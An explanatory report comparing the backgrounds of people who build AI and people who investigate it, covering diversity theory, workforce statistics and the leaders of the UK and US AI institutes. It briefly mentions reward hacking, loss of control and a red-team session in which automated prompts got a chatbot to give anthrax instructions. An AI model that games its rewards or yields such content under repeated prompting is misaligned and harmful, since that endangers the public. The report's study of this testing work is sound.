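# Who investigates AI systems and who builds them: differences in background and their effects

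## What the comparison covers and why background might matter

Companies, universities and some governments build artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Other people test and audit those systems, try to break them and write about the harm they do. Commentators often say these investigators have different backgrounds from the builders, for example that they include more women or more social scientists. That may be true of only some kinds of investigation. Even where it is true, the difference may not affect what investigators find.

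### Builders, investigators and background

Builders are people who design, train or lead the development of AI systems. Investigators work to find, measure or explain the risks and harms of those systems, inside or outside the companies that build them. Some investigators carry out audits, which are structured outside tests of a deployed system against a stated standard, such as equal error rates for men and women. Others do red-teaming, in which they try to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. A third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests AI systems it did not build.

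Some people both build and investigate AI systems. A safety researcher at an AI company may train a model to refuse dangerous requests and then measure how often it still complies. A professor who trains a small model to study how it goes wrong is in much the same position. A contractor whom a company pays for three weeks of red-teaming investigates the system but has no say in its design. A chief executive who warns in public about catastrophic risk is still a builder, because warning is not his job. Counting company safety teams only as builders leaves only outsiders as investigators, while counting them as both puts some people in both groups and may narrow the gap between the groups.

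"Background" also needs to be divided into demographic background (gender, race and nationality) and professional background (discipline, earlier career and employer). The two are often correlated. If sociology departments employ more women than computer science departments do, a comparison of sociologists with computer scientists is partly a comparison of women with men. Employer is the most difficult trait to deal with because it is part of professional background but could also explain almost any difference that might be attributed to gender, nationality or training.

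### Safety, ethics and security

Investigators work in several research communities, three of which come up constantly.

AI safety is research on misalignment (a system pursuing aims its makers did not intend), misuse, loss of human control and catastrophic risk from capable systems. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could end human life. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned those worries into engineering questions, such as how to stop a system from collecting its reward without doing the task, and how people can supervise work too large or difficult for them to check. Roytburg and Miller also point to the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers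 to where they do the most good and treats preventing human extinction as a priority.

AI ethics is research on harms AI causes to people and groups, such as discrimination, privacy loss and decisions nobody is accountable for. According to the same account, its roots lie in critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. When a system causes harm, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified goal, while ethics researchers tend to ask whose interests the goal served and what past inequalities the data carried into the system. The two communities seldom write papers together. Roytburg and Miller put homophily, the share of collaborations between members of the same group, at 83.1% across safety and ethics authors.

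AI security is the work of protecting AI systems from attackers, and other systems from attacks that use AI. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) distinguish safety work, which protects the world from the AI system and has mostly dealt with accidents, from security work, which protects the system from adversaries who adapt to each new defence. The two views can lead to opposite conclusions about the same finding. Suppose a tester tricks a chatbot into explaining how to build a bomb, and the instructions turn out to be useless. Someone who looks only at the resulting harm may be unconcerned, but a security specialist would consider the failed guardrail a fault regardless of what the chatbot revealed. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree on these definitions, and that some in security treat safety as part of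 their own field.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who say that investigators' backgrounds matter are usually making some mixture of three claims:

1. Investigators differ from builders in background.
2. The difference changes which risks people study.
3. The difference changes how others receive the findings.

Headcounts can show whether the two groups differ, but not what effects those differences have. Investigators could come from forty countries and still study the same few problems as the builders because the same foundations fund both groups. Two groups could also match on every demographic measure but study quite different things because one of them trained in law. And people may disbelieve a finding for reasons unrelated to who reported it, such as the finding being wrong.

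There are nonetheless serious arguments from philosophy and from mathematical models of teamwork for expecting an effect, and they support different parts of the list.

### Standpoint theory and the choice of questions

Standpoint theory holds that people's place in society affects what they can notice. It began with Marxist ideas about what workers can see of capitalism that owners cannot, and feminist thinkers reworked it from the 1970s. Its central idea, which the philosopher Alison Wylie calls an inversion thesis in *Standpoint matters*, is that those whom a society pushes to the margins may know some things better than those it favours.

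Sandra Harding (1993) argues in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* that what people do all day shapes what they understand, and that the activities of those at the top of a society limit what they can see of it. Ordinary scientific method does not fully correct for this, because colleagues can catch one researcher's prejudice but not an assumption that nearly the whole field shares. Harding proposes starting research from the lives of marginalised people, because those lives raise questions that the accepted picture leaves out. Her main example comes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Women did most of the feeding, cleaning and nursing, which freed men in ruling groups for abstract work. The better the women did it, the less it looked like work to those men, so sociologists did not think to ask why women had the job.

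The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* gives a useful test for how far an advantage of background carries over to other subjects. Anyone who claims an advantage for some social position has to specify, among other things, which subjects the advantage covers, what produces it and whose view it improves on. Limited claims of this sort are uncontroversial. For example, a car mechanic is better placed than a driver to know what is wrong with the car. A similarly limited claim about AI is that people whom a system keeps misidentifying are likely to notice the problem before its designers do, and the 2018 audit of face-analysis software is an obvious case to try it on. The claim that women understand the risks of AI better than men does not meet the test, because it specifies neither a particular risk nor a reason for the advantage.

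The standard objection to standpoint theory is that it confuses the origin of a claim with its truth. If an audit reports that a program makes more mistakes on one group of faces, the report's accuracy does not depend on who wrote it, and anyone with the program and the photographs can check it. Harding replies that the questions come from marginalised lives, but the answers may well lie elsewhere, for instance in what policymakers do. She considers a good starting point necessary for objectivity but not sufficient.

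The reply works, but it narrows what the theory can support. The theory gives a reason to expect that background affects which risks people study, but not a reason to trust a particular finding because of who made it. Harding also maintains that research begun this way gives a less distorted picture overall, but that is a claim about results and needs evidence case by case. She adds that anyone's research can begin this way, which people who count researchers by background tend to miss. A man can begin from Smith's question. So even if the theory is correct, a change in who does the research need not change what they study, and existing researchers might change their questions.

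### Diverse teams and the Hong and Page result

Hong and Page (2004) made a separate argument about teams in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They asked whether an organisation should hire the top scorers on a test or pick at random from a pool of competent applicants. They found conditions under which the random group does better, and summed up the result as "diversity trumps ability".

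Hong and Page's main evidence is a computer simulation. It uses a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A "problem solver" is an ordered list of three different step lengths between 1 and 12, such as (1, 4, 11). This solver checks the point one step ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then does the same with four steps and eleven steps, and repeats the cycle until none of the three leads to a higher value. There are 1,320 such lists. Hong and Page ranked them by average result and had teams of ten work in relay, each solver starting where the last one stopped. Over 50 trials, the ten best solvers averaged 92.56 and ten random ones averaged 94.53. The best solvers had similar lists, so they stopped at the same points.

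Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which rests on these assumptions:

- No solver ever makes things worse.
- No solver finds the best answer from every starting point.
- Wherever one solver gets stuck short of the best answer, some other solver in the population can improve on it.
- One solver is better on average than all the rest.

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example of how the assumptions work together. The example has four possible answers, and the table shows which answer each solver moves to.

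| Starting answer | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |

If every starting answer is equally likely, solver 1 averages 0.75 and the other two about 0.69. But solver 1 gets stuck at b, and so would a team of fifty copies of it. If solver 2 joins the team, it moves from b to c and solver 1 then moves from c to d, so the mixed team scores 1 from every start.

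The proof's weak point is its reliance on many copies of each solver. In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, explained the proof with a die whose six faces stand for six solvers. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce a team that includes all six. If the die is thrown 10,000 times and only the best fifty results are kept, the team will almost certainly be fifty copies of the best solver. The team with all six wins, which is unsurprising, and employers don't choose among thousands of copies of six applicants. Thompson also found that the theorem is false as printed, because two different answers can have the same value and leave the whole team stuck. It holds only if no two answers tie. Hong and Page had acknowledged that the top performers are identical only because of the simplified version they printed, and that in the general version they are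 merely similar.

Thompson also found that, in the simulation, teams chosen to be as different as possible on Hong and Page's own measure did worse than the median random team. She concluded that the benefit came from randomness, which also helps many computer algorithms. Later work has contradicted this conclusion. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) reran the simulation on 1,000 random landscapes with teams of nine, and the random team won 97.6% of the time. They then built teams without any randomness, choosing members so that their lists covered as many different step lengths as possible, and those teams beat the random ones. Having more methods to try helped the teams, and Hong and Page's measure had captured that badly.

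Yet Grim and colleagues also showed that the result is easily reversed. In the original model, the value at one point gives no clue to the value next door, so a solver that does well on one problem is merely lucky and will probably do badly on the next. When they smoothed the landscape so that neighbouring points had related values, success began to carry over between problems, as it does with real expertise. Past a modest level of smoothing, teams of top scorers won by a small margin, but random teams won again when there were many more methods to draw on. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when. It seems fair to conclude that a mixed team can beat a team of the best, but we can't infer from these models whether it would do so when looking for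 faults in an AI system.

The diversity in Hong and Page's model is diversity of method, which they call functional diversity and distinguish from identity diversity. They thought it plausible that race, gender and age, along with training and experience, influence how people tackle problems, but their model does not show this. They also warned that demographically mixed groups often have more conflict and less trust. Others have used the result less carefully. Grim and colleagues list papers that cite it as a reason to recruit more people from under-represented groups into science, and a Supreme Court brief that used it to support diversity in the armed forces. For AI, the result applies more directly to professional background, because a security engineer and a sociologist probably use different methods, while two engineers of different nationalities who took the same degree may not.

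The other obstacle, which gets less attention, is that every solver in the model works on the same problem and agrees on what a better answer is. Romaniega states this assumption explicitly, but safety and ethics researchers often disagree about what a better answer is. The model therefore gives some reason to expect that a mixed team will find more of the faults it looks for, but it doesn't explain why one team looks for discrimination and another for deception.

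### Who gets believed

In her book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker gave the name "testimonial injustice" to cases where prejudice about a speaker's identity leads a listener to believe her less than her evidence warrants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, women commonly experience this when others ignore or interrupt their questions and challenges, or do not accept them as experts.

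If this happens in AI, people could ignore a sound finding because of who reported it, and a company could go on selling a faulty system. Such bias is difficult to prove in a single case. A manager who rejects a critical paper may be prejudiced, protecting a product, or right that the paper contains a mistake, and more than one of these can be true. Professional background makes bias even harder to identify, because training is sometimes good evidence of reliability. A listener can fairly trust a cryptographer over a lawyer on a question about encryption, but is very likely being unfair if he trusts a male cryptographer over an equally qualified woman. Showing that people are treated unequally therefore requires comparing the responses to work of about the same quality from different speakers.

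### Confounders

A confounder is a third factor that could produce an effect that observers attribute to background. Suppose two engineers, a man and a woman, run the same test on the same chatbot and find the same fault. He works for the company that makes the chatbot and has signed a confidentiality agreement, so he reports the fault only internally. She works at a university and publishes within the month. Only her finding is public because only she was free to publish, but an observer could wrongly conclude that she saw something the men inside the company had missed.

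Funding and official remit can mislead in the same way. A government institute told to study biological weapons will report on them, whoever works there. The remedy is to isolate one factor at a time by comparing people of different backgrounds who have the same employer and assignment, or people of similar background who work for different employers, but such comparisons are rare in AI.

They can also mislead. If AI companies seldom hire people with a certain background, then where people work depends partly on their background, and a comparison within one company will miss any effect background has by keeping people out. In the example, if she was at the university because the company had turned her down for being a woman, then her gender did contribute to the published finding, though not by making her more perceptive.

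## Counts of who builds AI and who investigates it

Several organisations count the people who build AI, at least by gender, and their figures mostly put women at around a quarter. There is much less evidence on investigators. One estimate gives the number of people who work on AI safety, but not their gender, race or nationality. For ethics and security, the nearest evidence comes from degree statistics and from authorship studies that are several years old. The first of the three claims, that investigators differ from builders in background, is therefore largely unsettled.

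### Women among the builders

The most recent figures come from a LinkedIn study of AI jobs, published in August 2026 and reported in Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026). LinkedIn took its hiring figures from members' profiles. Women made up 26% of new hires into AI roles in the United States in 2025, compared with half of new hires into other roles. They made up 18% of new hires with the title "member of technical staff", which is common at AI labs for people who combine research with engineering.

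LinkedIn also studied current employees at about 15,000 companies in 27 countries. Women held 27% of AI roles at AI companies and 31% at other companies, according to Kishan (2026), in *AI's fast-growing, lucrative jobs leaving women behind across the globe*. The study defines an "AI company" as one where at least a tenth of the jobs are explicitly AI jobs, according to the journalist Josie Cox's account of it. This definition probably includes far more firms than the handful that train the largest models. Women held 13% of the top executive posts at AI companies. Kishan compares that with about 19% in other industries, while CBS News' *Women are being left behind in high-paying AI jobs boom* compares it with 20% in technology as a whole.

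LinkedIn adjusted for country and type of job, since either could explain part of such a gap. Cox reports that, after the adjustment, women's share was nearly 10 percentage points lower in AI jobs than in other jobs, and about five points lower at AI companies than at other firms. It was about 15 points lower in the most senior posts than in more junior ones. Because the gap is larger for AI jobs than for AI companies, a bank's AI team may have a fairly similar share of women to an AI lab's.

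News outlets describe these figures somewhat differently. Axios and Cox present the 26% as hires into AI roles or occupations, whereas CBS News and Burleigh (2026), in *Women only accounted for 26% of hires in jobs with AI skills*, describe hires into jobs that require AI skills. The second description is broader, since a marketing job can require AI skills. HCAMag's *Women 'remain underrepresented' in AI roles despite jobs boom* reports that women hold 18% of "member of technical staff" posts, although the passage it quotes from LinkedIn's report is about hires. One year's hires can differ from the staff as a whole if companies have changed whom they recruit.

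The counts also depend on which jobs are classed as building. Data annotators label the examples from which AI systems learn, and women make up slightly more than half of new annotators, according to HCAMag. The median listed salary is $51,000 for annotators and $223,000 for members of technical staff, Axios reports. Counting annotators as builders would raise the share of women, but annotators do not usually decide how a system works. The title "member of technical staff" covers both people who train models and people who test them for dangerous behaviour, so some of the people in LinkedIn's builder figures are probably investigators.

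### Race, nationality and training

For race and nationality, the best evidence concerns people just entering the field. The Computing Research Association (CRA) surveys university computing departments in North America every year. CRA's *Doctoral Programs* reports that the departments that responded awarded 1,909 doctorates in computer science in 2025. Women earned 414 (23.6%) of the 1,757 doctorates for which the departments reported gender.

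At least 50.4% of the computer science doctorates went to nonresident students, the category for people who came from abroad to study. Departments did not report residency and race for another 410 graduates, and excluding them raises the nonresident share to 64%. Of the 537 resident graduates, 58% were white, 31% Asian, 5% Hispanic and 2.6% (14 people) Black.

Both the groups that build AI and those that investigate it recruit from these graduates. Of the new doctorate recipients in the United States whose jobs were known, 62% went into industry and 32% into academia, and some people in both places go on to study what can go wrong with AI. If the people who build AI resemble these graduates, they are a very international group, and investigators would have to be unusually international to exceed them.

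Company diversity reports are limited evidence of who builds AI. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that fewer than 5% of employees at Microsoft, Google and Facebook were Black between 2018 and 2020. These reports cover all employees, including lawyers and sales staff, and predate much of the current AI workforce.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), has a much larger sample of established researchers. It uses data from Zeki, a company that identifies people through the papers, datasets and models they release. Zeki found 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, of whom 27.65% were women and 42% held a doctorate. In the United Kingdom, 27.4% were women and 51% held a doctorate. Women's share ranged from 17.5% in Japan to 32.3% in Saudi Arabia, and in almost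 every country it has stayed flat since 2010.

LinkedIn's education figures cover a wider group. CIO Dive reports that 91% of AI jobs, and more than 95% of the best-paid ones, go to people with at least a bachelor's degree. Doctorates are less common. Even among published authors in the United States, fewer than half have one.

Zeki's data leave out China, where organisations released 30 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 50 in the United States. The data therefore cannot show the nationality of builders worldwide. They also include many people who do not work on general-purpose AI systems, since healthcare and bioinformatics are among the most common specialisms. Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, including 42 from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The staff who built those models could differ a lot from the average AI author, and the AI Index does not count them separately.

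### How many people work on AI safety

The AI safety field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Of the 1,100, about 600 were in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. The estimate is based on a list of 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations, with the staff of each worked out mainly from their websites.

The estimate undercounts some groups and overcounts others. It leaves out academics who study safety without belonging to a safety organisation, and probably a good deal of work at Chinese research institutes. It counts 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, although someone who works there suggested that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work fits the description. The technical list includes Apart Research twice, and the non-technical list includes the AI Now Institute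 and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which belong more to AI ethics.

The safety field is too small to distort the figures for builders, even allowing for a large error in its estimated size. If all 1,100 safety workers were among the 220,520 American authors and half of those workers were women, removing them would lower women's share of the authors from 27.65% to 27.54%.

The list gives organisations and staff numbers, but no information about who the staff are. Surveys give a little more detail. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* combines three surveys from 2021 and 2022 and breaks the answers down by experience, academic or industry employment, and the continent where people took their first degree, but not by gender or race. One of the three, by the group AI Impacts, covered machine-learning researchers in general. The other two were small and reached people interested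 in safety, many of whom did not yet work on it. One had 61 respondents, and about 120 people answered the most-answered question in the other.

Neither of these two smaller surveys has a meaningful response rate, because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation. AI Safety Support ran the larger one, and a former staff member estimated from the timing of the answers that half of the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. A gender breakdown of that sample would therefore have partly described his viewers.

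Surveys of the effective altruism movement and of training fellowships have a similar weakness as substitutes. Most effective altruists do not work on AI safety, and fellows are often early in their careers and may leave the field.

It is therefore unknown whether technical safety researchers are more or less diverse than builders. The most reasonable guess is that the two groups are similar in gender and training, because many safety researchers come from the same computer science departments as builders and some work for the same companies. The field is so small that the answer could change quickly. For example, if 20% of 600 technical researchers were women, one new institute that brought 30 more women into the field would raise their share to almost 24%.

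### Ethics, auditing and security

The evidence that researchers are more diverse than builders, at least in gender, is stronger for AI ethics than for AI safety, but it is indirect. In 2025 women earned 45.5% of North American doctorates in information, nearly twice their share in computer science. The field studies how people and institutions use computing as well as the technology itself. If ethics researchers come from information schools and the social sciences more often than builders do, women probably make up a larger share of ethics researchers than of builders. But CRA's figure for information covers only 143 graduates and doesn't show how many of them went on to study AI.

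The largest authorship studies were designed for other purposes, so they don't settle who builds AI and who investigates it. For *Computer Science Communities*, Cheong, Leins and Coghlan (2021) collected papers from nine areas of computing but explicitly left out AI ethics, which they described as an emerging area. Auditors are even harder to count because they have no single professional register, and many carry out audits as one part of an academic or consulting job.

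Cheong and colleagues counted male and female authors on papers published between 1969 and 2020 and found more men in all nine areas, including computer security and AI. But people who publish papers on computer security are not the same group as people who defend company networks, and few of the papers from that period would have been about attacks on modern AI systems. It is unknown whether AI security specialists are more diverse than builders, and this evidence gives no reason to think they are.

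Women's share also varies widely within AI research. *Voices of Her* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2023) puts it at 27% in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle text and speech, and at 13% in robotics. An ethics group with 25% women would look more diverse than the roboticists but slightly less diverse than the language researchers, so the result of a comparison can depend on which builders are chosen.

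### Inferring gender from first names

Both authorship studies inferred gender from first names. Cheong and colleagues discarded authors who gave only an initial and looked up the other names in a free database. They sent names missing from it to a commercial service with better coverage of names from outside the English-speaking world. Ding and colleagues were stricter, accepting a name only if it belonged to one gender more than 95% of the time in American social security records and a set of medical authors.

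Ding and colleagues' sample was 78,066 AI researchers with at least 100 citations. Under the strict rule, they classified 7,036 as women and 32,074 as men, and could not classify the other 38,956, about half the sample. Their headline figure of 18% women is a share of those they could classify. The true share would be 9% if none of the others were women and 59% if all of them were, though both extremes are very unlikely. If a quarter of the unclassified researchers were women, the overall share would be 21.5%, close enough to some of the LinkedIn figures to change the comparison.

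East Asian and Indian names are especially likely to be in the missing half, and Chinese names lose their gender markers when written in the Roman alphabet. A group with many Chinese and Indian members will therefore lose more of its people from the count. A comparison of builders with investigators could end up comparing women among American builders with American names to women among investigators generally.

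Ding and colleagues report that 16% of the women worked at one of the ten organisations that appear most often in the data, such as Google and Stanford, against 6.6% of all researchers. They suggest that large organisations may have stronger diversity requirements, or that women who stay in research are exceptionally talented. Some of the difference may instead be between people who work in the United States and people who work elsewhere. All ten organisations are American, and the women counted all have names that American records could classify, while "all researchers" also includes people whose names could not be classified.

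Wrong guesses also tend to inflate the smaller group's share, even when the error rate is the same for both groups. If 200 of 1,000 researchers are women and the method misclassifies 5% of each gender, it counts 40 of the 800 men as women and 10 of the 200 women as men. The result is 230 women, or 23% instead of 20%.

Cheong and colleagues also counted a name each time it appeared, so someone with thirty papers counted thirty times. This is a fair way to measure who publishes most, but not how many people work in a field. Neither study could identify non-binary researchers. Both are now mainly useful as historical records, since the first study's coverage ends in 2020 and the second appeared in 2023, when the safety field was much smaller.

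Asking people about their background avoids having to guess it from their names, but the results depend on who answers. Abdulsalam and colleagues surveyed people who work in AI between November 2023 and March 2024, partly at a large machine-learning conference and largely through groups for women and minorities in AI. Of the 796 who completed the survey, only 239 said they were men. They expected minorities to be overrepresented and were studying how people felt treated at work. The sample makes sense for that purpose but would give a badly wrong count of the AI workforce.

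### The counts side by side

The rows below use different definitions, places and dates, so a gap of a few percentage points between two of them means very little.

| Group | What the figure covers | Women | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hires into AI roles | United States, 2025 | 26% | Axios |
| New members of technical staff | United States, 2025 | 18% | Axios |
| People in AI roles at AI companies | 27 countries, study of 2026 | 27% | Kishan |
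| Top executives at AI companies | 27 countries, study of 2026 | 13% | Kishan |
| AI authors and inventors | United States, 2025 | 28% | Stanford HAI |
| New doctors of computer science | North America, 2025 | 24% | CRA |
| Technical safety researchers | About 600 full-time equivalents, 2025 | Unknown | None |
| AI ethics researchers and auditors | Nearest substitute: new doctors of information, North America, 2025 | Unknown (45.5% in the substitute) | CRA |
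| AI security specialists | Nearest substitute: authors of computer security papers, 1969–2020 | Unknown (fewer than men in the substitute) | Cheong and colleagues |

### Two ways to state the same gap

Even a perfect count could cause confusion, because people can describe the same gap in two ways that sound contradictory. In an invented example, 20% of 10,000 builders and 35% of 1,000 investigators are women. Women make up a larger share of the investigators, but there are more women among the builders (2,000 compared with 350).

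| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Investigators | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |
| Total | 2,350 | 8,650 | 11,000 |

Of the 2,350 women, 350 (about 15%) are investigators, compared with 650 of the 8,650 men (7.5%). A woman in this imaginary field is therefore about twice as likely as a man to investigate AI instead of building it. Yet 65% of the investigators are men, and almost six times as many women build AI as investigate it. The claims that women are drawn to investigating AI and that investigating AI is a mostly male occupation can both be true.

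The gap also depends on who counts as an investigator. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 builders are company staff who test models full-time, and that 20% of them are women, as among the other builders. Counting them as investigators instead gives 1,500 investigators, of whom 450 are women. Women's share of investigators falls from 35% to 30%, while their share of builders stays at 20%, so the gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to 10.

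## Who leads government institutes, independent evaluators and company safety teams

Surveys provide little information about who investigates AI, but the careers of the people who run the best-known testing institutes are public. Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests advanced AI models, and most of the institutes' leaders have come from government, science or AI companies. Both governments changed their institute's remit before appointing its most recent directors, which suggests that politicians set the broad agenda and leaders work within it.

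### The British institute's leaders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before and after release. Henry de Zoete became its director in August 2026. According to his official biography, *Henry De Zoete*, he advised the prime minister on AI in 2023 and 2024 and led the strategy that created the institute. He also co-founded a company that switched households to cheaper energy deals, and has invested in more than a hundred start-ups. Earlier, he was digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*).

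Nate Burnikell, the chief strategy officer, is a civil servant. He was head of safety at the taskforce that became the institute in 2023, and later set its research strategy, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*. Both men still held their posts at the end of November 2026, when they wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as the institute's directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

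De Zoete's predecessor, Adam Beaumont, joined from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, in autumn 2025. He had been its chief AI officer and had led an AI research lab, according to his biography, *Interim Director*. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that he has since returned to GCHQ. The founding director, Oliver Ilott, was a civil servant who had led the domestic affairs team in the prime minister's private office. He had also been a researcher at the Institute for Government, a think tank, according to *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*.

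The technical leaders have closer ties to AI companies. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, previously led the governance team at OpenAI. The Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that she would give up the full-time post at the end of September 2026 and become vice-chair. Geoffrey Irving joined from Google DeepMind and became chief scientist. According to AISI's *About*, he and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor and entrepreneur.

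### The American institute's leaders

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and by October 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press report in La Nación.

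Three people have headed the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) since April 2026. The first, Collin Burns, lasted only days. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, which cites the Washington Post, the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Officials may have feared a conflict of interest, since he would have been testing his former employer's products, or they may have distrusted Anthropic in particular. The British government has given senior posts to people from OpenAI and DeepMind, so it evidently does not rule people out for having worked at an AI company.

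Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July. Fall had worked at the Office of Naval Research, directed the Energy Department's Office of Science and spent three years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that a department official described the appointment as interim from the outset. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head. He had come to NIST from Purdue University, where he was dean of engineering (NIST, 2026). The institute still had no permanent leader in November.

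### What the roster can and cannot show

The table covers both current and former leaders. For Irving, Summerfield and Hogarth, the post is the one AISI gave while Beaumont was director.

| Leader | Institute | Post | Earlier work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry de Zoete | UK | Director since August 2026 | Political advice, start-ups, investing | *Henry De Zoete* |
| Nate Burnikell | UK | Chief strategy officer since August 2026 | Civil service | *Nate Burnikell* |
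| Jade Leung | UK | Chief technology officer until September 2026, then vice-chair | AI company | Cabinet Office |
| Geoffrey Irving | UK | Chief scientist | AI company | AISI |
| Chris Summerfield | UK | Research director | AI company, university or both | AISI |
| Ian Hogarth | UK | Chair | Investing, start-ups | AISI |
| Adam Beaumont | UK | Interim director, autumn 2025 to August 2026 | Intelligence | *Interim Director* |
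| Oliver Ilott | UK | Founding director, until August 2025 | Civil service | *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence* |
| Collin Burns | US | Director for a few days in April 2026 | AI company | MeriTalk |
| Chris Fall | US | Director, April to July 2026 | Government and defence science | Bennet |
| Arvind Raman | US | Acting director since July 2026 | University engineering | NIST |

Three of the eleven (Leung, Irving and Burns) came from AI companies, and Summerfield may have too, but possibly none of them built AI there. Leung led a governance team, and Irving describes his last work at DeepMind as technical safety research. MeriTalk gives Burns' former employer but not his job.

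Three others came from government or politics, two from running scientific organisations, one from intelligence and one from investing. None of these accounts mentions a career in social science, but they mostly list jobs and leave out degrees, so a leader's sociology degree could easily go unnoticed. The roster leaves out gender, race and nationality because the accounts do not include the leaders' own statements about them.

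Percentages from such a list would mean very little. Three out of eleven is 27%, but counting Summerfield as a company recruit raises it to 36%, while leaving out Burns, who barely served, lowers it to 20%. A larger list would have the same problem if someone still picked the names by prominence. The cases are also not independent, because the same few ministers and officials appointed many of these people.

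The roster also covers only government institutes. Independent evaluators and company safety teams may recruit quite differently, but job titles alone don't show whether they do. RAND's *Staff*, for example, lists heads of AI policy, biological risk and AI security at the research organisation's centre on AI, but a head of AI security could have come from an intelligence agency, a software company or a university.

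It is just as hard to compare these leaders with the technical leaders of AI companies. Irving once worked for the company that Demis Hassabis co-founded and now chairs. According to The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind's Hassabis calls AI hacks 'early warning shots'*, Hassabis told a conference in Dublin in October 2026 that recent hacks by AI agents were "early warning shots" and that the world would eventually need an international standards body. A prominent builder can share the investigators' concerns, but one case does not show how the two groups differ.

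Leaders' backgrounds may also differ from those of the staff who do the testing. The British institute's roughly 100 employees come from intelligence agencies, academia and technology companies, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report in The Indian Express. Xander Davies, a computer scientist who joined from Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco, leads its red team. In one session, the team sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. The institute has done this kind of work under both a director from intelligence and its current one, who comes from politics and start-ups.

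### How the British remit changed

In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped bias from its focus. It also announced a new team to study criminal misuse of AI. In *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, Thian describes this as a move from building reliable and ethical AI towards fighting crime and security threats.

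That description probably exaggerates the change. An early AISI staff page, which still uses the institute's old name, gives the mission as equipping governments with "an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI systems". The later version refers to a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Both describe an institute that studies AI systems for governments rather than building them.

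The institute's later examples of its research are also broader than the word "security" suggests. They include cyber attacks, safeguards against misuse, whether models behave as intended, whether people can control models that do not, and how AI might influence people's views. Bias is not among the examples, so the change removed a central concern of AI ethics but kept much of AI safety.

A reasonable argument against dropping bias is that the institute gets access to some models before release, so it could look for discrimination before the public uses them. An argument for leaving this work to others is that an outside researcher can often test a product for unequal error rates with ordinary access, whereas judging whether a model's weapons instructions would work takes rare expertise and classified information. This second argument holds only if someone else has the money and access to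 do the audits.

Ilott was director both before and after the renaming, so a new leader's background does not explain the change. In August 2025 the government promoted him to interim director general for AI in the science department, where his responsibilities included the institute. Beaumont joined that autumn, more than half a year after the change.

The senior researchers had not changed much either. The early staff page lists six leaders: Ilott, Leung, Irving, Summerfield, Hogarth and another research director, Yarin Gal. Four of the six were still leaders while Beaumont was director, so largely the same people led the institute before and after the government dropped bias from its focus.

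Beaumont's appointment looks more like a result of the new remit than a cause. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, interpreted it as a further step towards security and defence and away from safety. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* also described it as confirming the focus on national security. Beaumont told Transformer that he wanted the institute to become "a lasting authority on AI security" and to build evidence that would let the government act in proportion to the risk. He did not mention bias, so his statement does little to answer anyone who objected to dropping it.

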